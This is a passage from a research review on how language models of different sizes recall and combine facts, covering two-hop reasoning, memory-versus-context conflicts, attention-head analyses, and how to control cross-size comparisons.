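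Size can't explain these differences, because the two models in each pair have the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters. A weaker or more diffuse trace in a larger model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the added size spread the fact more widely. Dream also shares Qwen's secondary contribution from early attention, even though it learned to predict text differently. Like the distilled DeepSeek models, it seems to have kept part of the pathway of the model it started from.

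## Do larger models combine two facts in a different way?

Comparisons so far suggest that small and large models combine two facts in the same two steps, although the first step is easier to detect in the largest models. Larger models answer more questions that combine two facts, but this is only weak evidence that they use a different method, because a model can also improve by knowing more single facts or memorising more of the combined answers.

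### Two hops or a shortcut

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would first work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother was Lula. Each of these lookups is called a hop. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts but doesn't appear in the prompt.

A language model can write down the bridge entity before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. The second hop is then an ordinary single-fact question. Latent two-hop reasoning is harder because the model has to answer immediately, so any intermediate step must happen inside the network. The layers run in a fixed order, so the model must identify Stevie Wonder early enough for later layers to look up his mother. More layers leave more room for that second lookup, which is one reason to suspect that large models might combine the two facts differently.

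A right answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. It may have learned a direct link between "Superstition" and "Lula" from a text that mentions both, or it may just guess a famous name. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such cases from 82,020 questions. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. This filter catches guesses and simple associations, but not memorised answers to the full question. Larger models can memorise more, so a shortcut could easily look like better reasoning.

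### Recall and consistency in Llama 2

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tests for each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The 45,595 prompts cover 52 kinds of question, such as who the mother of a song's singer is.

For the first hop, the researchers took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. The recall score is the logarithm of the probability of the bridge entity's first token, here the beginning of "Stevie Wonder". They then checked whether this score was higher than in a prompt with a different song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). Changing the relation is a stricter test because the song title stays the same,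 so a loose association between the title and the singer would not explain a higher score.

For the second hop, they compared the model's output for the two-hop prompt with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ × [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

Here p₂ and p₁ are the word probabilities after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution favours words that are unlikely in the other. A higher consistency score therefore means more similar outputs. The researchers moved the vector slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and checked whether consistency also rose. If it did, stronger recall of Stevie Wonder was pushing the answer towards the name the model gives for his mother, right or wrong.

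The table shows how often each test succeeded in the layer where it succeeded most often.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different entity | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| First hop, different relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Larger models show more evidence of the first hop, but evidence of the second stays roughly flat. The number of question types with a second-hop rate above 0.8 fell as model size increased, from ten in the smallest model to seven and then five.

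The researchers also counted how often both tests succeeded on the same prompt, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. With a different entity, the peak rate was 0.46 in the 7B model and didn't increase with size. With a different relation, it rose from 0.38 in the 7B model to 0.43 in the 70B model, but the first hop can account for that whole rise. If the two tests were independent, multiplying their peak rates would give about 0.40 for the 7B model and 0.46 for the 70B model, slightly more than the observed values. So there is no sign that the larger model connects the two hops more tightly.

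Even the first-hop trend may have a cause other than larger models combining facts differently. Nearly all of the increase comes between 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the 70B model is also the only one of the three with grouped-query attention. Yang and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, whether or not it had learned the facts. A model that has never learned who sang "Superstition" can't recall Stevie Wonder from the song's title, so the largest model could score higher because it has learned who sang more of the songs.

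The kind of question mattered more than model size. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the first-hop rate with a different entity was at least 0.92 and the second-hop rate at least 0.82 in all three models. For other kinds of question, the researchers found almost no evidence of both hops. They say their results may be a lower bound, because they tested one layer at a time and looked for only one route.

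### Where each hop takes place

Biran and colleagues studied when each hop happens in six models from three families. They read the vectors with Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a separate prompt containing short descriptions of entities, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The model then continues the text, and if it describes John Lennon, the copied vector evidently contained information about him. Patchscopes can reveal an entity in early layers, where converting the vector directly into word probabilities often fails.

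The bridge entity typically appeared at the last token of the source entity ("Imagine"), and the answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. For correctly answered questions, the table gives the average layer where each first became readable, divided by the model's number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
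| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears before the answer. The answer appears at a smaller relative depth in the larger model of each family. The bridge entity also appears earlier in the larger Llama 2 and Pythia models, but later in the larger Llama 3 model. These average depths exclude questions where decoding failed, which for the bridge entity was between a quarter and just over half of the questions.

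The decoding method may be biased towards deeper models. Biran and colleagues copied each vector into every layer of the separate prompt and generated three continuations per layer. That gives 96 chances to find the entity in a 32-layer model but 240 in an 80-layer one, so the answer could seem to appear relatively earlier in Llama 3 70B only because there were more attempts. I would not treat these shifts as evidence of a size effect.

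### Feeding late vectors back into early layers

Sometimes a model answers both single-fact questions correctly but fails on the combination. Biran and colleagues suspected that it finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes. The largest gap was in Llama 3 8B, where it appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes.

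The researchers tested the idea with back-patching. They recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The vector then went through the layers in between a second time. The next table shows the share of failures for which at least one pair of later and earlier layers produced the right answer.

| Model | Back-patching at the source entity | Back-patching at the end of the prompt | Possible layer pairs |
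|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% | 496 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% | 780 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% | 496 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% | 630 |

If extra layers solved the timing problem, back-patching should have less to repair in deeper models. Its success rate falls with size in Llama 2, rises in Llama 3 and goes both ways in Pythia. But the rise in Llama 3 may reflect the number of attempts, because Llama 3 70B has more than six times as many layer pairs as Llama 3 8B, and one pair that works by chance is enough to count as a success. By the same rule, back-patching kept all the originally correct answers correct, which means only that at least one pair did no harm to each answer.

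The experiment shows that many failures can be fixed without giving the model new knowledge. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a practical way to improve a model, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

### Chains of more than two facts

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models work through the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops. The two-hop results agreed with the earlier ones. In Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at the subject's last token around layer 5, and the answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 10.

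With four hops, however, Llama 3's final answer was readable at the end of the prompt by layer 4.2 on average, before even the first bridge entity appeared at the subject (layer 5.6). Liu and colleagues propose that early MLPs recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer. The early trace of the answer would then be a tentative guess.

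GPT-J didn't show the same reversal. On four-hop questions, its answers still appeared later (layer 9.5 on average) than the first bridge entity (layer 5.4), though these averages come from only 42 questions, compared with 275 for Llama 3. The paper reports that hunches had a stronger effect in weaker models and on longer chains. This might mean that models rely less on hunches as they improve, but the two models are similar in size and come from different families, so the comparison reflects a difference in ability, not size.

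The six-model comparison has a milder version of the same puzzle. In three of the four Llama models, the average layer for the bridge entity at the end of the prompt was later than the average layer for the answer (35.2 versus 30.7 in Llama 3 70B, for example). These averages cover different subsets of questions, so they don't prove that the order was reversed for any single question, but they suggest that the model can start producing the answer without first having a readable copy of the bridge entity at the final token.

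### Bridge heads in Gemma 2

Reading an entity from a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested whether the model does, using causal mediation analysis on the 27-billion and 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The prompts were puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the answer is "Ottawa" and the bridge entity is Canada. The model has to infer from the examples that each answer is the capital of the city's country.

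The researchers took the output of selected attention heads from a puzzle about telephone calling codes and inserted it into a puzzle about capitals. If the calling-code puzzle ends in "Oshawa" and the capital puzzle in "Florence", heads that carry the finished answer should promote Canada's calling code, while heads that carry the country should promote "Ottawa", which isn't the answer to either puzzle.

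In the 27B model, the heads' output carried information about the country. One pair of heads in layer 24 had the strongest effect. An experiment moved this pair's output from university puzzles to city puzzles. The capital of the country in the university puzzle, which had usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands, then entered the ten most likely answers at least 73 per cent of the time and became the top answer more than 40 per cent of the time. The paper describes these heads as resolving the bridge entity, but the intervention took place at the final token, so the heads could instead be moving a country that earlier layers had already found at the city's name, as the Patchscopes results would suggest.

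The 2B model also had a few heads that carried information about the country, but their effects were weaker and their outputs separated countries less cleanly than those in the 27B model. The two strongest groups were at broadly similar relative depths to the main groups in the 27B model: layers 15 and 22 of 26, compared with layers 24 and 35 of 46. The paper conjectures that larger models have more specialised parts for handling such concepts.

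A difference in how accurately the models solved the puzzles could explain the weaker effects just as well as a difference in size. The 2B model's accuracy ranged from 23 to 72 per cent across six types of puzzle, much lower than the 27B model's. In the 27B model, the heads had much less influence when the prompt contained two examples instead of twenty. The mechanism can therefore be strong or weak in the same network, depending on how clearly the prompt defines the task. Separating the effects of size and accuracy would require puzzles that both models solve equally well.

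### Facts that models learn separately

Researchers can rule out memorised two-hop answers by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on fictional people, their spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. The training data included worked examples of two-hop questions for 450 sets of facts. For another 243 sets, it included only the individual facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing.

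All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without that step, all four performed at chance. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models, but GPT-4o is the larger, and it did no better here than GPT-4o-mini or the open models.

The researchers then tried to fix the timing in Llama 3 8B. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would process them in the right order. Performance stayed close to chance. Adding a training signal meant to make the model represent the bridge entity in layer 10 didn't help either. So hopping too late can't be the whole explanation, at least for newly learned facts, which models may store differently from facts learned in their original training.

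The models succeeded in other conditions. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, because it had already learned who created Python. Models could also combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but that the relation between this ability and model size remains unclear.

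*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a specially trained model also did the first hop before the second. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation, and the second hop began after that.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of a size threshold for combining facts stated in the prompt. In its simplest test, the prompt gives three people's birth years and identifies other people born in the same years, and the model must give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would be right a third of the time. When the prompt contained no other text, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored more than five points from chance, and even they weren't reliable. Because the model doesn't have to recall the facts, the test can't show how a larger model retrieves two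 facts from its parameters.

### Better answers without a known change of route

Evidence on how accuracy changes with size is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations, so the gap between the two didn't shrink. When Balesni and colleagues gave newer models the questions from *Hopping Too Late*, the gap in accuracy with and without chain of thought seemed to narrow with scale, but they warn that the models might have memorised some of the answers. In a stricter test from November 2024, which excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, scale helped only marginally.

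Commercial models have improved since then. In informal tests in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved some newly written questions with four or five hops without visible reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed. One question started from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and Sol in 30 per cent. The difference between the models was large, but the tests covered only 24 prompts.

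Astra's improvement may not be due to its size. One suggested explanation is that Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once, which would give it a second chance to look up a fact, much as back-patching does. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence. Outside researchers can't test either explanation without access to the values inside both models.

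## Do larger models rely more on memory and less on the prompt?

When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, larger models tend to give the memorised answer more often. But this trend differs widely between model families, and it can disappear when researchers reword the question. Part of the trend exists only because small models never learned some of the facts. When the prompt contains the right answer, the evidence comes from two models trained on different data, which is too little to show an effect of size.

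Testing whether a model used the prompt or its memory requires different methods depending on whether the two agree. If the prompt says that the capital of France is Paris, a model will answer "Paris" whether it copies the word or recalls it, so researchers have to look inside the network to find the source. If the prompt says that the capital is Lyon, researchers can usually tell the source from the answer.

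### When the prompt contains the right answer

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) studied how such passages affect factual recall in Llama 2 7B and in Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The study used 1,209 prompts, such as "Eavan Boland was born in". For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five passages of about twenty words, only one of which contained the answer ("Dublin" in this example).

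Wadhwa and colleagues ran causal tracing on 50 of these prompts, with and without the passages. In Llama 2, the average indirect effect of the MLPs at the last subject token was 0.2 without the passages and 0.0375 with them. Phi-2 showed a similar drop. The researchers concluded that both models copy the answer from the passages and hardly use their parametric knowledge.

The tracing results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. When the prompt had no passages, the researchers added noise only to the subject, but when it included passages, they added noise to all of the passage text as well. Restoring the same site then repairs a smaller part of the damage, so the measured effect could shrink even if the model used its memory just as much. The example prompt also instructs the model to use "the context information and not prior knowledge", which may be part of the reason the models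 used less memory.

Attention knockout avoids the problem with the noise. Without the passages, preventing the final token from attending to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 95 per cent in Llama 2 and by nearly 60 per cent in Phi-2. With the passages, it did so by less than 5 per cent in both models. The direct route from the subject in the question clearly matters less when the answer is in the prompt.

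However, blocking attention to the answer in the passage lowered the answer's probability by only about 20 per cent in Llama 2 and 25 per cent in Phi-2, so the answer must also have reached the final token another way. Other words in the passages could have carried it. It could also have come from the model's memory, because the researchers blocked only the name in the question and the passages repeat Boland's name. As with backup heads, blocking both sources together would be a better test.

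### Why the two models can't be ranked

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured the size of the vector that attention moves from the subject to the final token, using the method Yuksekgonul and colleagues had applied to Llama 2.

| | Llama 2 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject, without passages | 9.0 | 72.6 |
| From the subject, with passages | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| From the answer in the passage | 7.1 | 20.9 |

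Vector lengths have no common unit across models. Each model rescales its running vector before using it, so if every part of a network wrote vectors ten times as long, these measurements would grow tenfold but its answers would stay practically the same. The eightfold difference between Phi-2 and Llama 2 when there are no passages therefore doesn't mean that Phi-2 takes eight times as much information from the subject.

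Comparing each model with itself removes the difference in units. The subject's contribution fell by 38 per cent in Llama 2 and by 85 per cent in Phi-2, which might suggest that the smaller model more readily stops relying on memory. But these averages include only the largest 5 per cent of contributions, so a few layers with unusually long vectors could dominate them. A long vector also doesn't necessarily have much influence on the answer.

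Even a perfect measure couldn't isolate the effect of size here, because the two models were trained on different text. Phi-2 might store these facts more weakly because its training data mentioned them less often.

The results are also uncertain because some figures differ in a later paper by many of the same researchers, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024). They report that the indirect effect at the last subject token fell about tenfold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. The drop in Llama 2 was only fivefold in the earlier paper, possibly because the later paper describes the experiments as covering 1,209 prompts. The researchers also attribute the 20 and 25 per cent drops to blocking the subject without any passages, for which the earlier paper gives 95 and nearly 60 per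 cent, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The shortcut appears in both models in both papers, but neither paper tests a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

### When the prompt contradicts the model

Prompts that contradict a memorised fact have produced much more evidence about size. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 and Pythia models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing every country with every other country's capital, and counted how often a model answered with the memorised city (Warsaw) or the one in the prompt (London).

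Models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data. They were less likely to adopt a false answer if it was a well-known city, such as Beijing, than if it was an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models gave more memorised answers overall. As model size increased, the preference for memorised answers appeared first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

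Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were post-trained versions, trained further to follow instructions or reason. The table shows how often each model gave the memorised capital. The researchers sorted their prompts into ten equal groups by how common the country's name is, and each figure is the average over those groups.

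| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Memorised answers (%), in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.16, 0.41, 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 10, 15, 39, 64, 34, 44 |
| GPT-2 | 0.12, 0.36, 0.77, 1.5 | 5, 7, 13, 31 |
| Qwen3, base | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 14, 13, 21, 23, 28 |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 3, 4, 12, 29, 1, 12 |
| Ministral 3, base | 3, 8, 14 | 30, 43, 67 |
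| Ministral 3, instruction-tuned | 3, 8, 14 | 87, 88, 89 |
| Ministral 3, reasoning | 3, 8, 14 | 8, 30, 60 |

In Pythia, the share of memorised answers rises with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, then falls by almost half in the next larger model. Yu and colleagues tested models only up to 2.8 billion parameters, so their range ended at the peak. The other base models mostly follow the trend, but post-trained Qwen3 does not.

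Models of the same size can differ even more. Among the 14-billion-parameter models, post-training lowered the share of answers that gave the memorised capital from 28 to 1 per cent in Qwen3, while instruction tuning raised it from 67 to 89 per cent in Ministral 3. These results may not reflect how the post-trained models behave in normal use, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the chat format normally used with them, and limited answers to ten tokens.

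The researchers also tested five other kinds of fact, such as athletes' sports and books' authors. Over all six kinds, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was 0.53. It would be 1 if larger models always had a higher share than smaller ones, and 0 if there were no trend. Averaged over the kinds of fact, the correlation within a model family ranged from 0.20 in GPT-2 to 0.85 in the Qwen3 base models. For company headquarters in Pythia, it was negative (−0.56).

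The pooled correlation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 31 models are not independent. For instance, the three versions of Ministral 3 8B share the same original training, as do the two versions of Qwen3 8B with each other. Counting each base model once leaves about 20 models. The smallest models come mostly from older families, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from changes in training data and methods.

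### Small models often lack the fact

A model can't answer from memory if it never learned the fact. When Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement from the prompt, Pythia 160M completed only 13 per cent of the facts correctly, compared with 53 per cent for Pythia 12B. None of the GPT-2 models, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, could name the author of any book in the test. If such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, that doesn't show whether it prefers the prompt to its memory.

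This may explain much of the correlation with size, which was weakest for the kinds of fact that most of the models could recall. The pooled correlation was 0.81 for authors, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, both of which nearly all models above about a billion parameters could recall at least 85 per cent of the time. Comparing models only on facts they can all recall would show how much of the correlation remains.

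*That's Deprecated!* (2025) also reports that larger models stay closer to their parametric knowledge, in both question answering and code generation. It is the only one of these comparisons to include code. However, *Task Matters* (2025) reports that the effect of a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory depends on the task, even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Conflicts made little difference to tasks that require hardly any knowledge but substantially reduced performance on tasks that require a lot. A result for capital cities may therefore not apply to other uses of the same model.

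### How wording changes the result

Rewording the question can have a larger effect than changing the model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement but reworded the question, for example as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In post-trained Qwen3 14B, the share of memorised answers rose from 0 to 95 per cent. This result comes from the test on all 31 models. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 80 percentage points, which seems to come from an earlier test on Pythia alone.

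Larger Pythia models were more sensitive to wording. The gap between the wordings that produced the most and the fewest memorised answers was 23 points in the 160-million-parameter model and 90 points in the 12-billion-parameter one. The larger model could therefore seem to rely heavily on memory or not at all, depending on the wording.

Irrelevant text can also change how often a model relies on a false statement in the prompt. When the researchers inserted about a hundred words on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of prompts on which Pythia 2.8B preferred the false city rose from 29 to 93 per cent. The same paragraph lowered that share in several Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models.

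An experiment with negation suggests that small and large models use the prompt differently. When the prompt gave a wrong city as the capital, Pythia 160M preferred that city to the right one 96 per cent of the time. With "not" added to the statement, the figure was 97 per cent. The smallest model seems to repeat the city regardless of what the sentence means. In Pythia 12B, adding "not" lowered the figure from 51 to 9 per cent. Simple repetition can therefore produce a high rate of answers from the prompt, and the decline of such answers in larger models may be partly due to better reading rather than greater reliance on memory.

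### The attention heads that settle the conflict

To find out which parts of the models produce these answers, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each attention head contributed directly to the scores of the memorised city and the city in the prompt. In Pythia 1.4B, a head in layer 15 strongly favoured the memorised city. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26 to 86 per cent, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent.

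This head's weights mainly promote geographical words, and it doesn't control the choice between memory and prompt for facts in general. When the researchers made the same change on prompts about other kinds of fact, both memorised answers and answers from the prompt became less common. The change also affected how the model phrased its answers. The number that began by repeating "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, out of 62,992. Once a model has started to repeat the false sentence, it is likely to finish it with the false city, so the head may have influenced the answer by changing how it was phrased.

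Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, looked for such heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the true answer above the false one in 4 per cent of cases, and Pythia 6.9B did so in 30 per cent.

In both models, attention did more than the MLPs to decide between the two answers. Two heads in GPT-2 small supplied about 70 per cent of the contributions favouring the true answer over the false one. These heads attended mainly to the false word, "Google", and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". A memorised answer can therefore win because the model suppresses copying, even if its recall of the fact is no stronger. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, the true answer won half the time.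 Doing the same to three heads in Pythia 6.9B also raised its share to half.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of these findings in both models but found a mistake in the data. Ortu and colleagues had said that each model completed all 10,000 of its prompts correctly when the false statement was left out. Pythia 6.9B actually did so for 9,137 prompts, and GPT-2 small for only 5,179. This put the smaller model at a disadvantage, though apparently not a decisive one, since it still preferred the true answer only 5 per cent of the time on a properly filtered set.

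Rephrasing the prompt had a much larger effect. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 50 per cent of the prompts, about the same gain as from the change to its two heads. The original format makes a model more likely to repeat the preceding sentence. The new wording had less effect on the scores of the two larger models.

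Some of the true answers may not have come from memory. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and in most of these the answer was a company whose name was part of the product's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". A model could copy "Microsoft" from the subject without recalling anything. For most other topics, changing the two heads in GPT-2 small was less effective, and the false answer still usually ranked above the true one.

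Dotsinski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B. One of its heads strongly favoured the false answer, but the contributions to the true answer were spread over many heads. Switching off that one head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15 to only 22 per cent. So Llama's individual heads seem much less specialised, or the method failed to find the important ones. The researchers also converted Llama's vectors directly into word scores, a method that often fails in early layers. They found almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers, and the last layer alone accounted for about half of each final score.

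Either way, size is unlikely to explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, in which a few heads had a strong effect. GPT-2 small shows the same pattern as Pythia, though it is almost sixty times smaller.

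## How should a comparison across model sizes be controlled?

A controlled comparison changes model size and keeps everything else as constant as possible, including the training data, the facts, the prompt wording and the relative strength of the intervention. It should also measure how much results vary within one model, because a difference between two sizes means little if results differ just as much between two sets of prompts in the same model. None of the studies described so far does all of this for factual recall.

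Suppose researchers want to know whether the MLPs at the last subject token matter as much in large models as in small ones, and whether they act at the same relative depth. Their choice of models, facts or interventions can make size appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

### Choosing the models

The models should come from one family. Pythia's ten models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, share their training data and tokeniser. A shared tokeniser matters because it splits each name the same way for every model. If one model's tokeniser keeps a name as a single token and another's splits it into four, only the second model has to combine the tokens, and that extra computation could show up at the last subject token.

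Two model sizes are not enough to show a trend. With four or five, researchers would notice a reversal like the one in Pythia, where memorised answers became less common above 2.8 billion parameters.

Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B are a useful pair because both have 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, so researchers can compare them layer by layer. The larger model gets its extra parameters from wider vectors and MLPs, so depth can't explain a difference such as the extra step that Chughtai and colleagues saw in the larger model.

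Two models of the same size can differ because a number called the seed determines their random starting values and the order in which they see the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using a new seed each time. Copies of the same size usually reached similar accuracy, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two copies of the 410-million-parameter model had sudden jumps in their training loss and ended up as outliers. Researchers who compare only one copy of each size could mistake an outlier for an effect of size.

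The amount of training also changes the result. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced 160 facts through OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, at 40 points during training and once at the end. The number of attention heads that contributed to the model's output rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. The heads that helped only with particular answers changed the most. Between the last of the 40 snapshots and the finished model, the overlap in these heads was 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets, though more than two thirds of training took place between the two. Comparing a half-trained large model with a finished small one could therefore show a difference in the number of heads that has nothing to do with size.

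Training all models on the same amount of text doesn't necessarily bring them to the same stage of learning. Accuracy rose and then fell during training in the smaller PolyPythias models, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. After the same number of tokens, a small model can therefore be past its peak accuracy while a larger one is still improving. Researchers can compare the models once after equal training and once at checkpoints where they are equally accurate. If a difference appears only after equal training, it may reflect how well each model has learned the facts by that point.

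### Choosing the facts

Researchers should test each model on the facts that all the models know and, separately, on all the facts that it knows. The shared list keeps the questions the same but leaves out harder facts that the smallest model doesn't know. Testing each model on its own list includes those facts, but the questions then differ between models. Reporting results from only one list can be misleading. In the Pythia models, for example, the trend in how many attention heads are responsible for recall partly reversed on the shared facts.

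How common the facts are also affects the comparison. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. Their main analysis covers 16 dense models (models without separate experts) from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 and fitted this formula:

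quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Size alone accounts for 42 per cent of the variance in quality, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60 per cent. The formula predicts a quality of about 0.25 both for an 8-billion-parameter model asked about a topic with a million works and for a 70-billion-parameter model asked about a topic with a thousand.

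Larger models also recalled more obscure works. The median paper among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. If each model is tested on the facts it recalls correctly, the large model's facts will therefore be rarer, and a difference in pathway could come from that rarity rather than model size.

These results are limited because the number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to how often a given fact appeared in training, and because Smith and colleagues used a single prompt. They also measured how well models recall references, not which internal parts do it. But frequency also seems to affect how models represent facts internally. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined when a simple linear formula can turn a subject's vector into the object's,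 for instance a country's vector into its capital's. In OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J, such a formula was much more likely to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in training. Once the average number of these joint appearances passed a certain threshold, the formula usually worked even early in training.

Researchers should group facts by how often they appear in the training text, then compare model sizes within each group. The training text for Pythia and OLMo is public, so researchers can count how often each fact's subject and object occur together.

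#### Having a fact and retrieving it

A model can store a fact and still fail a test of it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia 410M on invented countries and capitals. One copy first saw facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other also saw them in four other forms, such as questions and instructions. Both copies then learned the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

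When the researchers tested the new facts as statements, both copies gave the right capital more than 99 per cent of the time. When they used a list form that neither copy had seen in training, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got none right, and the other got 97.7 per cent. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help the first copy. A researcher who used only the list form would have concluded that it had learned none of the capitals.

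The effect of a prompt's wording can also be mistaken for a difference in pathway. Jang and colleagues took the vector just before the answer from the statement prompt and inserted it at the same place in the failing list prompt. Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 per cent, whereas replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect. If a large and a small model respond differently to a prompt's last few words, they may therefore differ at the final position even when both enrich the subject in the same way.

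The invented facts were added by finetuning, and facts that appear in many forms in a model's original training data may be easier to retrieve. But researchers should still test each fact in several wordings, count it as known if the model answers most of them correctly, and use the same wordings for tracing in every model.

#### Recall and guesswork

A correct answer may not come from recall. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling a fact about the author or guessing from her Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined a standard set, also drawn on by Geva and colleagues, of 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on shortcuts like this for 510 of the prompts, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have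 memorised.

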